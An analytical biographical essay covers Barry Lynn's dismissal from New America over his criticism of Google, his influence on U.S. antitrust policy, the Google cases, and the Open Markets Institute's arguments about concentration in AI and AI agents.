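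The article made her famous among academics and strengthened calls to break up the technology companies. By then Open Markets had also turned much of its attention to them. It argued that Google in search, Amazon in retail and Facebook in social media had become gatekeepers, and that officials overlooked the danger because the services were cheap or free.

### The conference of June 2016

In early 2016 Lynn and several colleagues had dinner with Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had read some of their articles. One of her aides soon told Lynn that Warren wanted to give a speech on antitrust. She gave it that June as the keynote of an Open Markets conference, where she said "I love markets", criticised Bork's approach and warned that "competition is dying". The speech was the most prominent endorsement the program had received. Lynn's team also tried several times to get language aimed at Amazon,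 Facebook and Google into the Democratic Party's 2016 platform, but it was removed each time.

New America had changed by then. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former State Department official and Princeton dean, had become its chief executive in 2013, when Schmidt was chairman. Under her it moved to a building a block from the White House, and its annual rent rose from $1.3 million in 2014 to $3.3 million in 2016. Over the same two years, according to Washingtonian, corporations' share of its revenue rose from 5 to 12 percent. Going into 2017, it expected its net assets to fall by $11 million.

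WIRED reports that New America had received $21 million since 1999 from Google, Schmidt's family and the family's foundation. That averages a little over $1 million a year, compared with New America's 2016 revenue of $38 million. New America could have survived without the money, but a chief executive with a deficit to close would not have wanted to lose it.

On 22 June 2016, a few days before the conference, Slaughter emailed Lynn in some distress. She was about to meet Susan Molinari, Google's top lobbyist, and wanted to be able to explain why Google had heard nothing in advance about the event or Warren's part in it. In his reply, which The Intercept obtained, Lynn wrote that he had told colleagues about the conference and had even asked New America's Open Technology Institute to co-sponsor it. The co-sponsor he eventually found had invited Google employees to join a panel. He did not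 think it was normal practice to alert a company to events or articles. He added that Warren had first planned to speak at New America's own annual conference in May, and that he had discouraged this to avoid embarrassing the leadership.

Slaughter was not satisfied. She told Lynn to "just THINK" how he was "imperiling funding for others", and explained that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google. The conference went ahead, and the two reached a truce.

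### From the fine to the dismissal

On 27 June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion, about $2.7 billion, for using its dominant search engine to give its own comparison-shopping service an illegal advantage. The Commission gave Google 90 days to stop or face further penalties (European Commission, *Antitrust*, 2017).

Lynn published a statement of about 150 words the same day, now available as the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Applauds the European Commission's Finding Against Google*. He congratulated Commissioner Margrethe Vestager and urged American officials to build on her decision by acting against Google and other dominant platforms, including Amazon. Vestager had ordered Google to treat rival services equally, but Lynn wanted American officials to go further and separate the ownership of a network from the ownership of whatever is sold on it. He cited the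 Microsoft case of the late 1990s as a model, although in 2001 an appeals court threw out the order to split the company.

The statement soon disappeared from New America's website and came back a few hours later. Accounts of those hours differ. Lynn told the *Wall Street Journal* that Slaughter rang him to say she had just spoken to Schmidt, who was "pulling all of his money". WIRED points out that he had not told the *New York Times* this. The Week's *Google-funded New America Foundation cuts Google critic*, which summarises the *Times* report, says that Schmidt complained to Slaughter by email. Slaughter denied that Schmidt had contacted her before the statement came down, but did not explain why it was removed. She wrote that she had wanted to give "the funder" notice of it. Perhaps New America removed the statement so that she could send it to Google herself, which would fit both her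 denial and the statement's quick return.

A Google spokesperson confirmed that Schmidt was displeased. Schmidt also asked New America to stop listing him as its chairman emeritus, according to a letter from board co-chair Jonathan Soros reported in the Washington Examiner's *The Do-Not-Think Tank* (2017).

On 29 June, two days after the statement, Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave. In an email recording their conversation, she blamed his repeated failure to notify and cooperate with others when his program's work affected them. She offered him two months to turn the program and its eight full-time employees into a separate organisation. They would agree on a "common narrative" about the reasons, and neither would disparage the other.

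Lynn replied on 3 July. He wrote warmly of Slaughter and accepted that they should settle things quickly, but he denied behaving unprofessionally. As he understood the conversation, she had told him that his team had to leave because of Google's response to the statement. Slaughter wrote back that she was "absolutely not" acting on any response from Google, and that his behaviour had troubled her and his colleagues for over a year.

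Negotiations over the spin-off continued through the summer. Lynn then took the story to the *New York Times*. The night before the story appeared, his wife and a neighbour's teenage son helped him load his library into the family car, because he expected to lose his office the next morning. New America dismissed him when the *Times* published the story on 30 August.

Slaughter tweeted that the story was "false", and several hours later that its facts were "largely right" but its interpretation wrong. In a formal statement that day, *New America's Response to the New York Times*, Slaughter (2017) called it "absolutely false" that Google had lobbied for the program's expulsion. She said that she had been trying to set up Open Markets as an independent program under Lynn, as New America had done with other programs, and that his refusal to meet New America's standards of "openness and institutional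 collegiality" had made it impossible to keep working together.

### What the emails establish

The same day, New America (2017) released three of Slaughter's emails "in the interest of transparency", without Lynn's replies. WIRED obtained three more from the same conversations. The six emails show that Slaughter expected Lynn to consider how Google would react. In 2016 she told him that holding a conference without warning the company put his colleagues' funding at risk. But the emails contain no demand from Google to change or withdraw anything, and nobody in them objects to the substance of Lynn's work. They also don't mention Schmidt withdrawing his money, so the only evidence for that claim is Lynn's account. Soros told the staff that Google and Schmidt "did not threaten funding", in a letter quoted in Benton's *New America Chair Says Google Didn’t Prompt Critic’s Ouster*.

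What Slaughter said on 29 June remains uncertain, because the only two accounts contradict each other. Lynn recorded his within days, long before it could have brought him any publicity. But New America had supported his program for a year after the quarrel over Warren, and Slaughter pointed out that Google had known his views for much longer than that.

Slaughter's distinction between what Lynn published and how he treated colleagues is reasonable in principle. An employer can fairly expect notice before an employee releases a statement that will anger a major donor. But advance notice mattered so much here because of who the donor was. Slaughter told her staff a week later that "basic courtesy" required warning funders of bad news, according to a recording that Washingtonian obtained. When the magazine later asked her about this, she said there had never been a rule.

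Other incidents suggest that Lynn's case wasn't isolated. In 2015 Steve LeVine, a New America fellow, was investigating a battery company whose chief executive had raised the idea of funding the think tank. Slaughter passed the executive's complaints to LeVine's editor, and later apologised. Franklin Foer, another fellow, said he learned that New America's chief fundraiser had tried in a meeting to distance the think tank from his 2017 book on the dangers of big technology companies. New America replied that people at the meeting remembered it differently, and that it had paid for the writing of the book and promoted it heavily. But Christine Rosen, who resigned her fellowship over Lynn's dismissal, wrote in the Washington Examiner that she had never felt any pressure to soften her criticism of the technology industry.

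Most likely, Slaughter had been losing patience with Lynn for a year and Schmidt's displeasure made her act. In that case, Google would not have had to ask for anything. Open Markets made a stronger allegation in its statement, that Google had pressed New America to suppress its work. Even without such pressure, the episode is a good example of what Lynn had been warning about, because a company that gives away enough money can influence people who are merely afraid of upsetting it. A Google spokesperson told Vinik that the company respects the "independence, personnel decisions, and policy perspectives" of the groups it supports.

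### The quarrel in public

Twenty-five current and former fellows wrote to New America's board on 2 September that "nothing less than the integrity of the institution is at stake," according to The Hill's *Think tank’s fellows lash out over firing of Google critic*. The signatories included George Packer of the *New Yorker* and Nikole Hannah-Jones of the *New York Times*. A spokeswoman for New America welcomed the letter and promised candid answers.

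Slaughter had already published a longer defence on Medium on 1 September, two days after the *Times* report. She criticised Lynn as a colleague and called his new organisation "the opening salvo of one group of Democrats versus another" before the 2020 election. This was partly true, as Lynn did want to change the party, but it had no bearing on why he had lost his job.

Soros made a more relevant complaint when he told the staff that the press coverage came from "a targeted communications campaign" and that Lynn's team had planted a sympathetic story in the *Times*. Mullins later confirmed that the newspaper had acted on information from Lynn. Vinik found that the team had a website ready when the story came out, with a drawing of Google as an octopus. Lynn was about to start an organisation that needed money and attention, so he had a strong incentive to tell the story in the way that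 hurt Google most. That is a good reason to be careful with what only he can vouch for, above all the phone call, but it doesn't affect the emails or Google's own confirmation that Schmidt was unhappy.

The board stood by Slaughter, who remained chief executive until June 2026, according to Princeton University's *Anne-Marie Slaughter*. It hired a management consultant, Jon Huggett, who interviewed nearly 40 people connected with New America. He reported that they did not generally attribute Lynn's departure to pressure from a funder, and that most of the employees he spoke to were confident of their intellectual independence. Few of the interviewees can have known what passed between Slaughter and Schmidt, so the finding is better evidence of opinion inside New America than of the cause of the break. Huggett also found that morale had collapsed.

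New America began publishing how much each donor gave and for what purpose, which watchdog groups praised. It decided against an official policy on whether staff should warn donors about work they might dislike.

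## What has Lynn done as head of the Open Markets Institute, and what does he say about AI?

Lynn took his team, including Khan and Stoller, out of New America in 2017 and turned it into the Open Markets Institute. Zephyr Teachout chaired the board, and Lynn planned a staff of 20 to 25, compared with eight full-time employees at New America. Stoller later moved to the American Economic Liberties Project, a Washington organisation that Lynn's former deputy Sarah Miller founded in 2020 and that makes much the same case as Open Markets.

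Lynn was still executive director when Hendrix (2026) interviewed him that October for *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* The Open Markets Institute (2025) says in a submission on federal AI policy that it is based in Washington and Brussels. It runs ten programs, on subjects including farming, health care, the news media and AI.

### *Liberty from All Masters* and the Senate testimony

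Lynn's third book, *Liberty from All Masters* (2020), expands on the history in *Cornered*. He argues that the US founders built an "American System of Liberty", a body of law meant to stop anyone, whether a king or a company, from holding arbitrary power over a citizen. In his account, later generations used it to control the railway, the telegraph and modern finance, until the Reagan administration abandoned it. The history is selective. Lynn treats the law for settling the Northwest Territory (later Ohio and its neighbours) as a plan for a society of small owners, but Congress also sold a large tract there to a private land company. He does concede that the founders' political equality covered only white men.

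In *Competition Policy for the Twenty-First Century*, his Senate testimony of 11 March, Lynn (2021) argued that even when prices are low, a monopoly threatens democracy if it is free to treat customers differently. A farmer can safely criticise a railway's owner if the railway must charge every farmer the same posted rate, but not if it can raise his rate alone at will. Lynn thinks book publishers fear Amazon in this way, and news publishers fear Google and Facebook. In a passage that Harper's (2024) quoted from his October cover story, he added that a newspaper that takes Google's money "will think twice" before joining a fight against it.

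His main example in the testimony was TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker. A chip shortage had stopped assembly lines at General Motors, Ford and Volkswagen. Lynn blamed the shortage mainly on TSMC, which he said had chosen not to build enough capacity because it could earn more by making customers compete for scarce chips. The carmakers did not complain, he said, because they feared getting even fewer chips.

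This is a weak example. Carmakers had cancelled orders early in the pandemic and then wanted them back, which gave them another good reason to keep quiet. Many of the chips they lacked were older and simpler, not the advanced ones in which Lynn said TSMC had a monopoly. And in January 2021 TSMC had announced that it would invest at least $25 billion that year, up from about $17 billion in 2020, which a company that wanted the shortage to last is unlikely to have done.

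The proposals are better than the example. Lynn wanted Congress to make dominant companies, including Google, Amazon and Facebook, offer everyone the same service at the same price, first come, first served. He also wanted to restore the rule that a company serving other businesses should not compete with them, which would presumably stop Amazon from selling its own products alongside other merchants' products on its site. Such rules would protect merchants from retaliation, though a strict version would also forbid some differences that people like, such as student discounts.

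Lynn wanted "bright line" limits on mergers based on market share, and offered the Justice Department's 1968 guidelines as a rough model. Under those guidelines, the department would ordinarily challenge a merger between two companies with as little as 4 percent of a market each if the four largest companies had at least 75 percent of it. Such limits let a company know in advance whether it may buy a rival, and judges need economists less. But someone still has to define the market, and a grocery chain with 4 percent of a city's sales may have 40 percent in one neighbourhood. Lynn would also presume it illegal for a dominant company to refuse to deal with rivals in order to suppress competition, or to make customers buy one product to get another.

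Finally, he wanted the government to treat antitrust, trade, patents and industrial policy for national security as one system. He pointed out that nearly every federal agency, including the departments of Agriculture and Defense, has some power over monopolies. This proposal best fits his work on supply chains, because a government can require or pay for a second supplier even when there is no merger to block.

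### How much did he influence policy?

The Open Markets Institute says in Lynn's staff profile that the Biden administration and the European Commission "fully embraced" his efforts to update antimonopoly law, and that the Trump administration "largely embraced" them. The Biden administration did much of what he had asked for. Khan became chair of the Federal Trade Commission in June 2021. In July, Biden signed an executive order with 72 measures on competition for more than a dozen agencies, which is close to the coordinated policy Lynn had described four months earlier. Jonathan Kanter took over the Justice Department's Antitrust Division that November. The two agencies' 2023 guidelines set a bright-line rule, though a far looser one than the 1968 rule: they generally presume a merger unlawful if it gives a company more than 30 percent of a market.

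But Congress never passed a law requiring the big platforms to treat everyone alike, which was probably the most important item on Lynn's list, so "fully" is too strong. The claim about Trump is even weaker. His officials kept the merger guidelines in force in February 2025, but he revoked Biden's executive order that August.

It's harder to say how much of the Biden policy was Lynn's doing, but the personal links are strong. He had hired and trained Khan. Kanter, then a lawyer in private practice, told Vinik in 2017 that it was hard to think of anybody "more central to the discussion than Barry and Open Markets". Tim Wu, who had relied on *Cornered* in his own writing, worked on the executive order in the White House. The British magazine Prospect calls Lynn the movement's "founding father".

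But others were also pushing for stronger antitrust enforcement. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook that December, while Trump was still president and before Khan or Kanter took office. In the Noahpinion post *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement*, the economics writer Noah Smith credits academic economists with much of the change, and says he had never heard of Lynn until 2026, after years of writing about market power. Lynn seems to have had most of his influence through the people he trained and persuaded. Without him, the government would probably still have sued Google, but Lina Khan might not have led the Federal Trade Commission.

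Lynn has kept his audience among Democrats since they lost the White House. The Open Markets Institute's *To Defeat Trumpism, Relearn America's Language & Levers of Power* summarises his *Washington Monthly* essay urging the party to build a system that no "homegrown autocrat or private king" could threaten. In *Are Democrats Finding Their Spines?*, Lehmann (2026) describes the institute's June 2026 conference, which Lynn opened by saying that Americans were "in a revolutionary mood". Senator Chris Murphy gave the keynote and Senator Chris Van Hollen also spoke. Both are possible presidential candidates for 2028. A decade earlier, leading members of Congress would not take Lynn's calls. Lehmann nevertheless thought the sessions on strategy showed how far the party was from being a credible force for economic populism.

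### The Google cases

Two federal judges have found that Google broke antitrust law, one in 2024 over online search and the other in 2025 over advertising technology, the systems that sell ad space on websites. Neither judge ordered a structural remedy, which would have split up the company or made it sell a business. The judge in the search case refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The remedy ruling in the advertising case, issued a few weeks before the October 2026 interview, kept the company intact but placed it under a monitor.

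Lynn told Hendrix that the findings were "a huge victory". He recalled that nine or ten years earlier, people had laughed at the idea of bringing such a case, and had laughed harder at the idea of winning it. He compared Google to Gulliver, tied down by many small people, and said that years in court had kept it from making disruptive takeovers. That last claim is doubtful, since Google agreed in March 2025 to buy the security company Wiz for $32 billion, its largest acquisition.

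Lynn called the remedies "cowardice", though. He thinks the judges' own findings pointed to a breakup, but that they "chickened out" when they were left alone, in an "echo chamber" of Google's making, to decide what to do with an enormous corporation.

Mihir Kshirsagar, who leads the Tech Policy Clinic at Princeton and once worked on antitrust and consumer cases, faulted the enforcers rather than the courts. He thought they had concentrated on proving that Google broke the law and had hoped the remedies would follow on their own. When Google said that separating its advertising systems was nearly impossible, the government had no engineers who could convincingly explain why it wasn't. Kshirsagar pointed out that Google advertises how well its Gemini models rewrite software, so the government could have asked why the separation should take so long.

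Kshirsagar's explanation is the better one, and Lynn said he agreed with "basically everything" in it. He said Kanter's team might have got a different result, and called the Trump Justice Department, which took over before the remedies hearings, "so chaotic". But if the government did a poor job of showing that a breakup was practical, the judges had a respectable reason not to order one. They also had the overturned Microsoft breakup as a warning.

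### AI and the same few companies

Lynn's institute published its first major report on AI in November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. According to the Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), a handful of large technology companies had already positioned themselves to control the technology by using their monopolies and co-opting other companies. The harms it expected included misinformation, the decline of journalism, lower pay for creative work and the abuse of smaller businesses, beSpacific reported. Lynn already blamed the platforms for most of these. At the launch, according to the institute, a *Financial Times* columnist interviewed Doha Mekki, Kanter's deputy, on stage. Two days later OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and one of the event's panellists cited the report in the *New York Times*.

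The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* sets out its current program, which largely applies Lynn's 2021 testimony to AI. AI service providers would have to give every business and individual equal access and service, make their systems work with other companies' products, and accept liability for harm. These requirements are modeled on the old rules for railways, telephone companies and utilities. The program names Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies leading the change.

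That list is a warning, but it also complicates the institute's argument. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed when *Cornered* came out, and both have become serious competitors to companies that were supposed to face none. But both also took large investments from the giants and rent computing power from them, which is presumably what the institute means by co-opting.

A 2026 essay in the *Minnesota Law Review* argues that AI is not a natural monopoly. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several could, usually because the upfront cost is enormous and serving each additional customer costs little. Water supply is the standard example, because a second set of pipes under the same street would benefit nobody. AI is somewhat similar, since training a leading model is very expensive and serving one more user costs little. But several companies have paid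 to train such models and still compete for the same customers, which is good evidence that the market can support more than one.

If the essay is right, the case for regulating AI companies like water companies is weaker, and ordinary antitrust enforcement would be more useful. Lynn's argument would still hold, because he wants equal-treatment rules for any company that others can't avoid, whether or not its dominance was natural. But he would have to show that customers can't go to a competitor.

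That may be easiest to show with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026), which presents the Open Markets Institute's new report *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026), warns that one company or a few could come to control them. Someone looking for a hotel with a search engine sees a page of results and can scroll past the advertisements, but an agent might simply book a room. Hotels would then have to please whoever runs the agent, and the traveller might never learn that another hotel was cheaper. The company running the agent would be a far more powerful version of the category captain in *Cornered*, the supplier that arranges its competitors' products on the shelf. Such control is still a forecast, though, and Colville's article opens with a list of six agents already on sale to the public.

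Other recent work by the Open Markets Institute applies Lynn's preference for separation. *Right of Way* (2026) calls for breaking up Google Maps and the driverless-taxi company Waymo, which have the same parent. *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) calls the idea that the government should take shares in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable". Lynn's testimony suggests one reason to distrust government ownership. He praised Woodrow Wilson and Louis Brandeis for trying to disperse power, and criticised Theodore Roosevelt for wanting to gather control of the economy in the president's hands. A government that owns part of a monopoly also has a financial reason to protect it.

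The hardest question for this approach is what to do if AI companies want to slow down together for safety. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay more capable models could look very similar. Some in the industry have therefore asked for an exemption. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request "a ruse" in the *Washington Monthly* and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has "real leadership" (Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*). Lynn does not appear to have taken a public position on the exemption.

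Hanley and Rao's suspicion is reasonable, because companies that agree on how fast to move could also agree on how to keep newcomers out. But breaking up the leading companies could make it harder to slow down. A company that slows down alone can be overtaken by its competitors, and the more competitors there are, the harder it is for them all to stop. A government could solve this problem by setting the pace itself, if it were willing to.

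### Chait, Smith and Lynn's reply

The fullest attack on Lynn is Jonathan Chait's *The Antitrust Theory of Everything*, published in The Atlantic in May 2026. Lynn had written in *Harper's* that he "helped set in motion a revolution". Chait considers the claim grandiose but "more or less correct", and thinks the revolution has been bad for the Democrats. Lynn has blamed monopolists for inequality, the rise of the radical right, racism, attacks on reproductive choice and the collapse of the news media. Chait argues that someone who traces every problem to one cause will reject all other solutions and treat the people who propose them as corrupt.

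Lynn gave Chait good evidence for the last point by telling him that Lynn's side had "largely won the intellectual debate" and that the only liberals who still disagreed were "those who are paid to do so". Lynn has some reason to ask who pays for research after his experience at New America, but the remark isn't true and doesn't address anyone's argument. Diana Moss, now at the Progressive Policy Institute, has wanted tougher enforcement for years. In passages that *Moss in The Atlantic* (2026) reprints, she said the movement's mistake was to treat antitrust "not as law enforcement but as a broad policy tool" for economic, political and social problems.

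Chait also points to a failed prediction. Lynn wrote in 2006 that Walmart and other dominant buyers were freezing the economy "into an ever more rigid crystal". Walmart then lost market share to Amazon and others without government intervention, and Facebook has lost share too. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that Facebook's parent, Meta, was not a monopolist, partly because of competition from TikTok. These examples count against Lynn, who tends to write as if only the law can weaken a dominant company. But the Walmart case is less damaging than it looks, because a supplier that escapes Walmart by selling through Amazon still depends on a giant company.

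Smith is the more troubling critic for Lynn's side, because he argued for years that market power was harming the economy and welcomed Khan's appointment. He still worries about corporate power, and more so because of AI, but he thinks the evidence has become less clear. Lynn told the Senate in 2021 that monopolists had cut wages by 20 percent or more in most industries and regions. Smith cites several research teams who found that concentration among employers has fallen in local job markets in recent decades, even as it rose nationally. If they are right, employers' power may still hold wages down, but it can't easily explain why things got worse. Smith also cites research that found markups roughly constant during the inflation of 2021 and 2022, which counts against Lynn's claim that concentration drove up prices.

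Smith also objects to the movement's choice of targets. Grocery chains and health insurers make very small profits, and he argues that a company without profits doesn't control its market. The Biden administration blocked a merger between the airlines JetBlue and Spirit, after which Spirit went out of business and 17,000 people lost their jobs. The case is a fair warning about blocking mergers, although nobody knows how many of those jobs this one would have saved. The argument about profits weakens the claim that monopoly raised food prices, but not Lynn's older concern about fragile supply chains, because a factory that a whole industry depends on is a risk whether or not it makes much money.

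Smith is plainly right about the economics. Fish costs more after bad weather at sea, and people use less electricity when its price rises, so Lynn is wrong to say that most prices are "entirely arbitrary and political in nature" and to put "market forces" in scare quotes. He could return to his older point that every market runs on rules, which is enough to support his policies.

The Open Markets Institute's *Our response to the article, "The Antitrust Theory of Everything"* comes close to saying that. It thanks Chait for recognising the institute's influence and states that economists "generally agree" that government policy helps to shape markets. This claim is much milder than what Lynn had written, and much easier to defend. In June Lynn sent a letter to the magazine's editor, Jeffrey Goldberg, who declined to publish it. Lynn then put it on the institute's website in *Barry Lynn Responds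 to The Atlantic*, with a complaint that Chait had "mischaracterized and misrepresented" much of the institute's work. Both replies say the institute strongly welcomes debate, which is hard to reconcile with telling Chait that the liberals who still disagree are paid to do so.
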